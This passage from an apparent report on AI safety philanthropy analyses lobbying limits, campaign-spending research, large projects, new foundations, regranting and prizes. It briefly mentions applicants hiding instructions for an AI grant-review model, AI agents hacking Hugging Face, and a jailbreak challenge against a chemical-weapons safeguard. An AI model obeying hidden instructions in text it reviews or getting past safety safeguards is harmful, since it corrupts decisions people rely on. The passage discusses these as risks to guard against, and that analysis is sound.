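Charities can do a limited amount of lobbying. Those that choose the 501(h) test can spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with a $5 million budget can therefore spend $400,000, or 8%. Charities reach the $1 million cap at a budget of $17 million, so a $100 million charity can spend only 1%. These rules favor small organizations. If independent charities with $5 million budgets spent a combined $1 billion a year, they could legally spend $80 million of it on lobbying.

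These limits apply to much of the new money. The OpenAI Foundation, the Public Benefit Fund and the Anthropic staff's money make up about three-quarters of the $450 billion in the four pools, and much of the staff's money is in DAFs or headed for them. The main exception is the founders' $112 billion, unless they move it into foundations or DAFs first.

The founders could easily afford to match the political spending of large technology companies and Fairshake. Eleven large technology companies spent about $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, across all subjects. Fairshake's $154.5 million averages about $77 million a year over a two-year election cycle. Matching both would cost $182 million a year, or about 3% of the $5.6 billion the founders would give away annually at a 5% payout. The law therefore still leaves AI safety a source of political money, but it makes the field depend on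 a few very rich people for it.

Ordinary employees can give directly to candidates. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations, worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average donor gave over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. If 1,000 employees gave that much, they would contribute only $12.5 million. Candidates can buy more advertising with this money than a super PAC could, though, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest rates shortly before an election.

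### Should donors move from research to advocacy?

In 2026 some people in the field urged individual donors to stop giving to research charities and fund lobbying instead. They argued that research groups were each receiving tens of millions of dollars, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, one of the largest in the field, spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. New safety techniques are also optional for companies until a law requires them. Large funders find it hard to pay for political work, so an individual's gift makes more difference there.

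The comparison with industry lobbying exaggerates the gap, because technology companies also lobby on taxes, trade and privacy. It also quickly became outdated. In February, when Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First Action, it said there were few organized efforts on the pro-safeguards side. By November that side had outspent the industry on elections, although much less money had gone to lobbying.

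Donors can generally deduct gifts to a research charity but not gifts to a 501(c)(4). A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million in cash to a research charity gets no deduction for the first 0.5% of income, or $25,000. The other $975,000 saves 35% in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750 after tax. For the same cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), which would need to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

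The hurdle is much higher for an early Anthropic employee who can still get the three-to-one match, because corporate matching programs generally exclude 501(c)(4)s. The research charity would receive $4 million, so advocacy would have to do about six times as much good per dollar. (The sums change if the donor gives shares.)

One reply was that donors should focus on whether a group does advocacy or research rather than on its tax status. MIRI, Palisade and PauseAI US are all charities that argue publicly for strong limits on AI, and most such groups are also short of money. A donor with a DAF can fund them without giving up the tax benefits. Others pointed out that Coefficient Giving (CG) had funded more policy work in 2025 than the argument implied, though mostly at charities. Donors also struggle to judge how good lobbyists are because so much of their work is private.

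At least one donor adviser has estimated that gifts to politicians and PACs are roughly five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. The midterms don't support that estimate, since a third of pro-regulation super PAC money went to one losing primary campaign. But they don't refute it either, because a single close win for a committed legislator could outweigh many losses. The case for advocacy is strongest for the first few million dollars to a competent group with almost no budget, which doesn't imply that advocacy could absorb a billion dollars.

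### What campaign spending and lobbying achieve

Research on elections suggests that returns to campaign spending diminish quickly. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt compared US House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, which helps separate the effect of money from that of candidate quality. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, brought a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election.

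Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. That finding makes the $15 million for Bores look more sensible, despite its result. It also suggests that safety donors will find relatively few races worth entering, because most House districts are safe for one party and few have a close primary where AI policy is at stake.

The evidence on lobbying is more encouraging but harder to apply. Raquel Alexander and colleagues studied a 2004 tax break and found that companies saved $220 in tax for every dollar they spent lobbying for it. Those companies wanted a narrow benefit that few people opposed, whereas AI safety groups want rules that some of the world's richest companies will fight. Karam Kang's 2016 study of energy lobbying is a better guide. Kang found that lobbying had a very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming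 law, yet the average return was over 130% because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

The same could be true of AI. Suppose a law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, and a funder wants at least half a point of risk reduction per $100 million, the minimum used earlier for safeguard programs. A $10 million lobbying campaign is worth funding if it raises the law's chance of passing by at least one percentage point, but a $100 million campaign would need to raise it by at least ten. If lobbying has very small effects, the smaller campaign could easily be worth funding even though the larger one is not.

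### Finding people who can lobby

With more money, AI safety groups could hire lobbyists fairly easily, because there are thousands of them. By one count, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists already work on AI, mostly for companies. Assuming each lobbyist costs $500,000 per year, $105 million would pay for 210 of them for a year. In early 2024, two of the main AI safety lobbying groups had ten registered lobbyists between them.

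Good lobbyists are harder to hire. In a 2012 study, Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that Senate staff who had become lobbyists lost an average of 24% of their revenue when the senator they had worked for left office. Clients were apparently paying for the connection as much as for any expertise. A safety group needs people with such connections and enough technical knowledge to notice when a compromise would make a bill useless. It also needs someone senior to direct them, and think tanks, companies and CG want to hire the same people.

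The Center for AI Policy, one of the two groups with registered lobbyists in 2024, has since closed. Its failure has been blamed on hiring mistakes and on funders who demanded too much of advocacy projects. There is also some evidence that jobs are scarce. One person in Britain with five or six years' experience in lobbying and good government contacts had seen only one or two suitable openings in AI safety in the previous six to twelve months. More money would help such people directly only if the organizations hiring them had competent leaders.

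### Backlash against rich donors

Badly spent political money can help the other side, whereas badly spent research money usually achieves nothing. When industry groups backed Darline Graham in South Carolina, her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The AI industry's fundraising also made AI a more visible issue for voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

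Many other rich donors did badly in November. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. All three candidates might have lost anyway in a bad year for Republicans. But AI safety donors also have a precedent from a Democratic primary. In 2022, a super PAC funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon with ties to effective altruism. Flynn lost after the spending became an issue in the race.

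Anthropic's wealth has already drawn attacks from the Trump White House, which in autumn 2026 sharply criticized effective altruism and highlighted the movement's less conventional interests, such as animal welfare and comparisons of the value of different lives. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicized a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, judged an adult's death to be two or three times as bad as an infant's. Opponents can use a founder's $100 million gift to a super PAC as a political weapon, just as they used this 16-year-old remark about charity.

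The attacks could also harm groups that take no part in elections. Safety groups need Republican support to pass lasting federal laws, and a Republican legislator may avoid a think tank if the White House has condemned its main donor. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

Donors can hide their names by giving through a 501(c)(4), but secrecy is also risky. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized Public First Action for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors, even though the field calls for AI companies to be open. A safer approach might be for founders to match small donations from people outside the AI industry. If each dollar from founders had to match one from the public, a group's budget would also show how much public support it had.

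### Grassroots campaigns and public communication

Grassroots groups recruit people to attend meetings, contact legislators and vote. Their most obvious recent success was over data centers. On election day, communities in 10 states voted on 41 local data center measures, and the industry lost 40 of them. The results show that people will turn out against AI companies when an issue affects them directly. But opposing a local data center is different from worrying about losing control of AI, and many of these voters might have no interest in safety testing.

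These groups can use money for organizers, travel and legal help. Humans First, a conservative group, recently held town hall meetings in 10 cities in six states. A donor could pay for 100 such tours, but each would need speakers local people trust, and the meetings would achieve little if nobody followed up with attendees. Large gifts can also make a genuine movement look like a front for its donors. Grassroots work therefore probably absorbs money more slowly than advertising, even if the groups hire organizers from other movements.

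Public communication can absorb much more money, and from more kinds of donor. A charity can spend any amount informing the public about AI risks, as long as it doesn't urge people to lobby for a bill or support a candidate, so foundations and donor-advised funds can pay for this work. ControlAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, briefs lawmakers and also works with popular online video makers. At an assumed $20 per 1,000 views, $100 million would buy five billion views, or about 19 for every adult in the US.

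An ad presumably changes far fewer minds on its fifteenth viewing than on its first. Kalla and Broockman also found that when early campaigning persuaded people, the effect usually faded before election day. Before paying for a national campaign, a donor could run the ads in randomly chosen cities and, six months later, poll people there and in similar cities without the ads. If support for regulation was about the same in both groups of cities, the campaign would probably not be worth its cost.

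## Focused research organizations and other very large projects

Donors can place $100 million in advertising with a single decision, and some would like AI safety to have research and engineering projects of the same size. In 2021 effective altruists began to call these "megaprojects". Todd (2021), in *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'*, meant projects that could spend $100 million a year well, at a time when most of the movement's projects could use about $10 million. (Elsewhere the word usually means a project costing $1 billion or more.)

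Megaprojects appeal most to funders who are short of grantmakers. The Future Fund's AI grants averaged about $260,000, so distributing $100 million in grants of that size would take about 385 grants. At 20 hours each, that is four years of one person's work. A grantmaker could spend a year investigating one $100 million megaproject and still save three-quarters of that time.

Todd argued that three megaprojects would do more good than ten medium-sized projects even if they were a third less cost-effective. Ten medium-sized projects at $10 million each cost $100 million a year, while three megaprojects cost $300 million and do as much good as $200 million spent on medium-sized projects. Total good doubles, but the extra $200 million does only half as much good per dollar, so the argument works for a funder willing to accept that lower return.

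*Megaproject* is also a slightly odd target because, as *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects* points out, the definition counts what a project spends, whereas donors care about what it achieves. Many of the ideas people proposed in 2021 were too small to qualify. One participant thought the idea most ready for funding was to replace the MacArthur Foundation's grants for nuclear policy, which came to about $20 million a year.

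### Could existing groups grow this large?

*Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* argues that a charity can rarely spend $100 million a year unless it delivers a physical product. In 2020 GiveWell spent about $6 million on its own work, while the Against Malaria Foundation spent $65 million delivering bed nets. At $400,000 per person, an AI safety group would need 250 staff to spend $100 million a year, which is more than a sixth of everyone in the field.

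Commenters replied that 19 US universities each spend over $1 billion a year on research, though that includes laboratories and equipment. Unlike universities, AI safety groups also often need recruits to understand one small field's way of thinking, though this may become less of an obstacle as research problems become better defined. Todd added that a $10 million research group might do as much good as a $100 million physical project, so staying small is sometimes right.

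In 2021, one commenter thought Redwood Research had a decent chance of eventually spending more than $100 million a year without losing rigor, though reaching that level might take many years. Five years later, Redwood's $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving (CG) would cover little more than a third of that amount, even if Redwood spent it all in one year.

According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI started in 2022 and had 15 researchers when it announced the funding, an average of about four added per year. It planned to add at least 15 more in the next year. If it grew to 30 and then kept doubling every year, it would take about three more years to reach 250 researchers. If it instead grew 40% a year from 30, it would take more than six. BlueDot Impact and Resolution plan to grow even faster.

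These are mostly plans, and there is little public evidence of how rapid growth affects safety groups. FAR.AI is expanding beyond research as it grows, which lets it hire from several pools of talent but gives the same few leaders more to oversee.

OpenAI, the extreme case, began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm because it needed more money for computing. Few safety groups face that much commercial temptation, but a donor who wants a safety group to grow 20-fold should ask who will control it afterwards.

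### Focused research organizations

A focused research organization (FRO) is a smaller and better-tested model. It is a time-limited non-profit start-up that builds one defined scientific tool or dataset, then closes or passes its work on. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick et al., 2025) describes a team of 10 to 30 full-time staff with $20–50 million to spend over three to seven years. An earlier description, in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, allowed up to $100 million.

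Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up FROs. Since 2021, it has secured almost $400 million and launched almost a dozen FROs, at an average of about $35 million each. Over five years, that is $7 million a year per FRO, so a donor spending $1 billion a year on FROs would need more than 140 running at once. Marblestone and colleagues estimate that there are perhaps 100 to 200 suitable problems in science. Funding all of them would cost $3.5–7 billion in total, while the high estimate of new money for AI safety is $5.6 billion *a year*.

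Early results look good, though the reports come mainly from people who run FROs or invented the model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone lists the largest map yet of how drugs interact with their targets, a global atlas for a method of removing carbon dioxide using seawater, and a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of protein analysis. A few FROs have become longer-lasting non-profits. Sam Rodriques, who proposed the model with Marblestone in 2020, said it was still an experiment. Nobody seems to have compared FROs with university teams given the same money.

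The FRO with the most obvious use in AI safety develops Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that computers can check. According to Lean (2026), the language has more than 250,000 installations, and its users include Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft. The FRO deserves only part of the credit, since Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013, eight years before Convergent was founded.

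None of the ten FROs that Convergent Research lists works mainly on AI safety, though one may soon. Convergent and ARIA, a British government research agency, invited proposals in areas including mathematics for safe AI and received nearly 100. Five teams won places in a six-month residency, one of them to develop hardware for enforcing rules on AI. Convergent is also considering FROs for controlling AI systems.

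Marblestone advises founders to say exactly what they will build. That suits a tool for checking code or chips, but it rules out much of alignment research, where people still disagree about what a solution would look like. Resolution, with its many rival approaches, is more like an open-ended institute.

### Verified software, and how fast its cost can fall

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for roughly 9,000 lines of code. At $400,000 per person-year, that is almost $900 a line, or about $90 billion for 100 million lines.

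Institute for Progress' *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposes a cheaper project, in which an FRO would use AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust, a language designed to prevent errors in how programs use memory. Such errors cause around 70% of the security flaws in C and C++, the languages the project would mostly replace. The project would cost about $100 million over five years, or $1 a line. The guarantee is weaker than a full proof, because a program with no memory errors can still do the wrong thing.

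Formal proofs have since become much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so an AI system can keep trying until it gets one right. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, finishing before a community effort that began in 2024. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. These properties are narrower than seL4's. For example, one proof rules out memory crashes only in single-threaded test programs and for inputs up to a set size.

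Falling costs help security, but they weaken the case for spending a large sum early. Suppose a funder spends $20 million a year for five years while the cost of securing a line of code halves annually. The last year's spending would secure 16 times as much code as the first year's, and more than half of the total. Saving all $100 million for the last year would secure 2.6 times as much code, but would leave all of it exposed until then.

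People would limit the project more than money would. The Institute for Progress expects human review to take longer than translation. The volunteers who maintain many libraries may not know Rust, and operators of critical infrastructure often keep running old versions of software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that lower-risk projects would verify widely used programs with under 200,000 lines of code and plan for adoption from the start.

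This is mainly cybersecurity work, which would make it harder for AI agents to break into other systems and for thieves to steal a powerful model, but wouldn't make the model more honest. Large software companies also have their own reasons to pay for it.

### Secure data centers and independent testing

Protecting the data centers that hold the most capable models is closer to AI safety, because someone who stole a model could remove its safeguards. The design work is fairly cheap. One estimate from the 2021 discussion was $30 million a year, enough for 30 leading designers of chips, operating systems and compilers at $500,000 each and 50 other engineers at $300,000 each. Most of the money would go to construction. If a data center cost $30 billion and stronger security added 5%, donors would pay $1.5 billion for each one.

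*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* suggests subsidizing physical security at AI companies. The companies would have to agree, and they already want to protect their models, so donors might pay for security the companies would have bought anyway. There may also be a limit to what money can achieve. One participant in the 2021 discussion said that everyone they knew in information security thought no feasible budget could stop a determined attack by a major government.

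An independent testing body is the very large project that most clearly counts as AI safety. The British government gave the body that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023. A private one might cost less. If each review took 11 weeks, as METR's examination of Anthropic did, ten teams of ten people could review each of ten developers about four times a year. The staff would cost $40 million a year, and if computing cost the same, the total would be $80 million.

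There is demand for such work. When AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyze the breach, Smith reported. But OpenAI chose to invite them, and a testing body without legal powers depends on such invitations, however large its budget. Government institutes have more authority, but Berger told Smith that they have struggled to keep staff. He thinks philanthropy can train people whom regulators later hire.

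### Pandemic defenses and checks on international agreements

AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, so some donors count protection against engineered pandemics as AI safety. Buying three disposable masks for each of 350 million Americans, at $3 a mask, would cost about $3.2 billion. This spending is easy to expand because factories make the masks and each additional one protects someone. Donors would still need to store the masks, replace old ones and get them to people quickly. Three masks also wouldn't last anyone through a long pandemic. Funders usually classify this work as biosecurity, and it would be useful in a natural pandemic too.

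Technology for verifying international AI agreements is much less developed. Inspectors might need to confirm that a data center isn't training a model larger than a treaty allows, without seeing the owner's secrets. Developing it has no standard price, but five rival FROs at $50 million each would cost $250 million over five years. They would compete for the few people who understand both chip security and arms control, and chipmakers and governments would have to accept the result. Verification work clearly counts as AI safety for people who think the world may need to slow AI development, but it matters much less to others.

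The table spreads the cost of all these projects over five years.

| Project | Total over five years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Translating critical software into Rust | $100 million | $20 million |
| Designing secure computer systems | $150 million | $30 million |
| Independent testing body | $400 million | $80 million |
| Five FROs for verifying agreements | $250 million | $50 million |
| Masks for every American | $3.2 billion | $630 million |
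| Extra security at five data centers | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

The first four projects rely on specialists and would together absorb $180 million a year, less than a tenth of even the low estimate of new money. None of them is a megaproject by Todd's definition. Masks and data centers would absorb almost 12 times as much, mostly for goods and construction. These figures are rough. A donor could fund several testing bodies instead of one, but they would compete for the same staff.

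*Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money* also suggests hiring people away from AI companies. On its most optimistic assumptions, donors could hire 250 of them for $7 billion a year, or $28 million each. It describes its whole list of ideas as a floor, for use once donors have funded the much better opportunities available now.

### The case against very large projects

Few founders in AI safety have run a project this large. A $100 million project needs people who have negotiated large contracts or managed supply chains, as well as the all-rounders a small charity needs, and such specialists are easier to find in industry and government. One essay discussed in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* argues that strategy and execution are largely separate skills, so a safety researcher could write the plan and an outside executive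 could carry it out. The organizer of the essay prize wasn't sure that a strategy can be handed over this way.

Convergent's experience suggests that even good founders find growth difficult. According to Marblestone and colleagues, some founders struggled to make important decisions quickly or manage a fast-growing team, and Convergent now recommends executive coaches and early hires from industry. Recruitment went better than skeptics had expected, except for some highly paid roles where technology companies compete for the same candidates, and a large share of AI safety jobs are of this kind.

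A large early commitment can also lock in a bad strategy. Convergent first gave many FROs fixed numerical milestones, then found that nobody could predict the right ones years ahead. Its teams now revise their near-term goals several times a year and choose points at which they will consider stopping.

*There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by someone at Apollo Research, proposes increasing grants in stages. A team would get $5 million to show that spending more on AI labor produces more safety, then $14 million to confirm it, then $108 million. If a funder started 16 projects and a quarter passed each review, it would spend $244 million and end up with one large project. Promising the full amount to all 16 would cost about $2 billion. Commenters worried that teams would improve whatever score the funder chose without making AI safer, and that each would work on its own score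 in isolation.

Funding a project in stages works best when a partly finished project is still useful. A donor who stops halfway through buying masks has still protected half the population, but a partly built system for verifying a treaty may be worthless.

Large projects also tend to go wrong. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies them, found that fewer than one in ten finish both on budget and on time, though most of his cases are projects such as railways and IT systems. Some failures start with an idea nobody tested. One critic complained that a group could easily spend $100 billion before anyone spent $100,000 trying to disprove its main assumptions. Paying skeptics $1 million to look for flaws in the plan for a $100 million project would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1% chance of stopping a project that would have achieved nothing.

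Governments are better placed than donors for several of these projects because they can distribute masks, require companies to accept inspectors and negotiate treaties. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to provide $50–75 million for its software project. But philanthropists can usually act first and pay for a prototype that a government may later adopt.

After philanthropists had funded most of the early FROs, the US National Science Foundation announced a program of up to $1 billion for similar independent labs, about 2.5 times what Convergent has raised since 2021. AI safety donors could pay for teams to spend six months preparing proposals for programs like this one. Ten teams of four people would cost about $8 million, and one successful proposal could bring in several times as much.

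## New foundations and ways of funding that need fewer grantmakers

Large projects save grantmakers' time, but few good ones exist, so donors will also need to make many smaller grants. They could set up new foundations with their own staff, or use methods that take less staff time per grant.

### The new foundations

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest newcomer. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's program to reduce AI's risks. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the program's four areas: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and effects on young people. Within a few months, he had more than $130 million of grants nearly ready. An even split would give model safety about $33 million, or 21% of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving's (CG's) technical team granted in 2025.

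The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than people to give it away. In August it described its team as still small and was recruiting for more than 20 jobs, including its first dedicated model safety grantmaker. It wants that person to investigate proposals and recruit founders, the same combination of skills that CG struggles to find. According to TNW, the foundation has already hired Jacob Trefethen from CG to lead its medical work. A new foundation that recruits from an existing one brings more money to the field without increasing the number of grantmakers.

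Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, so the board has safety expertise. The foundation plans to support independent testing of AI models, but it owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so a tester that takes its money may struggle to look impartial about the company.

Anthropic holds its Public Benefit Fund in a company it wholly owns, rather than a charity, so that the fund can switch between forms of giving. In late October, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. For now, the fund adds no safety grantmakers.

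Smaller funders are growing too. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit with 14 staff, makes grants and investments of up to $100 million a year, some of them for animal welfare. It gave away about $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Astralis gives about $25 million a year. Longview directed about $60 million in 2025 and might reach $350 million in 2026.

By rough public estimates, AI safety funders other than CG gave about $150 million in 2025 and will give about $780 million in 2026. CG's share would fall from over 70% to about 56%. The 2026 figure is nearly twice the $400 million estimate used earlier, mainly because it includes generous projections for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation.

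Donors can also pool their money, but someone has to run the pool. AI companies and philanthropists put over $10 million into the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

### Do more funders find better projects?

Funders with different views support work that a single funder would miss. Macroscopic, for example, pays for research on the welfare of AI systems, while Good Ventures has stopped funding research on whether digital minds can suffer. A second funder also gives groups another chance at funding when one grantmaker makes a poor decision.

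The drawback is that a project needs only one funder's approval, even if the others had good reasons to refuse. Suppose each funder independently approves 60% of good projects and 10% of harmful ones.

| Number of funders | Chance that a good project gets money | Chance that a harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 94% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 65% |

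As funders are added, most of the benefit comes from the second and third, while the danger keeps growing. Funders don't decide independently, which reduces both the benefit and the danger. Berger told Semafor that CG and the OpenAI Foundation compare notes. That should stop some harmful grants, but if one adopts the other's opinion, applicants lose their second chance. Funders could share evidence of dishonesty or danger while keeping their overall ratings private until each has decided.

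Having several funders can also delay a good project. If a group needs $1 million and either of two funders would pay it all if necessary, both may hold back in the hope that the other pays. Each could instead promise $500,000 on condition that the other does the same.

Another problem is that separate donors ask groups the same questions. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* notes that about 100 Anthropic donors raise different considerations from Moskovitz alone. If 100 donors each spent three hours questioning the same group, its director would lose 300 hours, or nearly two months of work. A shared file on each group would probably be more useful to new donors than 100 new foundations.

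### Regranting and shared funding rounds

Manifund, an online funding platform, has run regranting programs since 2023. A donor provides a budget, a regrantor chooses a project and explains the choice publicly, and Manifund checks the grant and pays it, sometimes within days. In 2025 Manifund made 234 grants worth about $6 million, with roughly one full-time person. One early regrant helped start Timaeus, which studies how AI models change during training.

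The average grant was about $26,000, so giving away $1 billion this way would take 39,000 grants. Larger budgets would help. If 100 regrantors had $5 million each and made grants of $185,000, the Future Fund's average, each would make 27 grants, which is manageable alongside another job. This would also use the judgment of researchers who don't want to become full-time grantmakers. But nobody seems to have compared the results of regrants made since 2022 with those of ordinary grants, and regrantors tend to know the same people as existing funders.

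A newer platform, grantmaking.ai, opens more of the process to the public. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. Applicants post mostly public proposals, anyone can comment, and three reviewers decide. The organizers set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to regrant, which is a cheap way to find people with good judgment.

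One reader worried that reviewers would follow the first comments or recognizable names, and suggested collecting their opinions privately before showing them the discussion. Brooks said the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round. Another organizer said there seemed to be too much funding and not enough great applicants. A better platform can't do much about that shortage unless it reaches people other funders miss.

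The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more mathematical process. Each of several recommenders estimates how much good a group's first slice of money would do, then its second, and so on. A computer program then goes through the recommenders in turn, giving each one's next slice to the group where that recommender estimates it would do the most good, given what the group has already received. The funders decide how much money each recommender controls and can adjust the result.

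A group can therefore win money if one recommender thinks it is excellent and everyone else thinks it is worthless. This suits a field whose experts disagree, though it also gives harmful projects more chances of being funded. The fund made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025, averaging about $390,000 each. Its 2026 rounds leave roughly five months between the deadline and the recommendations. Lightcone Commons, which uses the same process, allowed two months for its first round and aims for four rounds a year. Both still take weeks of experts' time.

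### Standard terms, unrestricted gifts and AI review

Y Combinator, a start-up investor, has funded more than 5,600 companies since 2005 with very little negotiation. Founders apply by a fixed date, the best applicants get a short interview, and those accepted receive $500,000 on standard terms. They then spend about three months preparing to pitch to other investors. Seldon Lab and Catalyze Impact run small programs like this for AI safety.

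A budget of $100 million a year would fund 200 new teams at $500,000 each, several times as many as the field now starts. Y Combinator accepts fewer than 1% of applicants, so choosing 200 teams as selectively would take over 20,000 applications a year. An AI safety program would have to accept weaker teams or grow slowly.

It would also lack Y Combinator's main safeguard. Most start-ups can fail without much harm to the investor because a few become enormously valuable, and customers and later investors soon identify those few. A safety non-profit that leaves the program has to ask CG or another funder for its next grant. The same grantmakers then still have to make the hard judgment about whether to fund it, though they have three months of its work to look at.

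Unrestricted gifts also save time, because the donor chooses a group but doesn't study its plans for the money. MacKenzie Scott has given away more than $26 billion since 2019, mostly in unrestricted gifts. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted grants, an average of about $307,000, to 163 US non-profits working in community services, arts and local journalism rather than AI safety.

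For AI safety, such gifts would suit groups with good records and unmet needs. They could also give a group's leaders enough security to hire for several years. But doubling every group's budget tomorrow wouldn't double the number of research leads, and many groups would have to leave much of the money unspent in the bank.

A foundation could give grantees AI services instead of cash. An OpenAI Foundation job listing, *Open roles*, describes research on whether this creates more value and where diminishing returns begin. Cash is more flexible, so donated services make sense mainly if the foundation can get them more cheaply than grantees can or offer access they can't buy.

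The OpenAI Foundation is also planning AI tools for checking applicants, matching them with funders and learning from past grants. Its advertisement for someone to lead this work, *Product Manager, AI-Native Philanthropy* (2026), offered $410,000 to $510,000, compared with a maximum of $300,000 for its model safety grantmaker. There is no record yet of how well the tools choose grants.

Screening applications with AI could save grantmakers a lot of time. If a funder received 1,500 applications and spent two hours on each, reading them would take 3,000 hours. An AI system that rejected 70% would cut this to 900 hours. Checking 5% of the rejected applications would take staff another 105 hours and show roughly how many good ones the system was rejecting. Without that check, the system might reject unusual ideas for years before anyone noticed.

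Applicants could also use a similar model to revise a proposal until it passed, or hide instructions to the reviewing model in the text. A funder using OpenAI's model to assess a proposal critical of OpenAI would need to test the model for bias. For now, AI review seems most useful for finding missing information, checking budgets and summarizing a group's previous work, all of which staff can verify quickly.

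### Paying for results

All these methods require someone to choose a person or project beforehand. With pull funding, a donor names a result and pays whoever delivers it, through a prize or purchase commitment, so the donor doesn't need to know in advance who is capable of delivering it.

The best-known modern example is the Ansari X Prize. In 1996 its organizers offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams from seven countries entered and together spent more than $100 million. SpaceShipOne won in 2004, and Richard Branson licensed its technology for Virgin Galactic.

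Most of those entrants can't have been competing just for the prize, so we can't conclude from their spending that $1 of prize money buys $10 of work. If 20 equally good teams compete for $10 million, each can expect to win $500,000 on average. Teams that cared only about the money should each spend no more than that, or $10 million in total. The rest of the spending presumably came from people who wanted fame, expected a space tourism industry or overrated their chances. A prize for an AI safety result that companies don't want to buy would attract less outside money. It would also add little capacity if the entrants were researchers who had left other safety projects.

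Prize money can go unspent if nobody wins. The Google Lunar X Prize expired in 2018 without a winner, although its teams had raised hundreds of millions of dollars and some later reached the Moon. In 2004, no vehicle finished a US military contest for driverless cars. The organizers doubled the prize to $2 million, and five vehicles finished the next year. Members of the leading teams went on to build Google's self-driving cars.

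Donors can spend much more through purchase commitments. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and donors added another $3.50 for the early doses. The $1.5 billion is enough to pay that top-up on about 430 million doses, or three doses each for 143 million children.

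By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one. By one estimate, the program saved 700,000 lives. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder found that poor countries caught up with global coverage about five years faster than they did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, though this isn't a controlled comparison. Two of the vaccines were already far along in development in 2007, so the money did more to build factories and speed up supply than to invent vaccines.

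AI safety donors could make a similar promise for outside audits. If an audit costs $1 million and donors pay half the price of the first 200, they would spend $100 million. The vaccine donors could rely on health authorities to decide whether a vaccine worked, but AI has no equivalent standard for a good audit, and a company might choose the least demanding auditor.

### What AI safety prizes have achieved

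AI safety has had several prizes and bounties, all of them small.

| Program | What it paid for | Amount paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, 2022 | Ways to make a model report what it knows, even when a false answer would look better | $274,000 | 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions from 197 proposals; problem still unsolved |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | Tasks that larger language models do worse | $55,000 of a possible $250,000 | 11 third prizes; no first or second prizes |
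| SafeBench, 2024–25 | New safety benchmarks | $250,000 | Eight winners |
| Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, 2025 | Getting past a safeguard against questions about chemical weapons | $55,000 | Four people passed every level |

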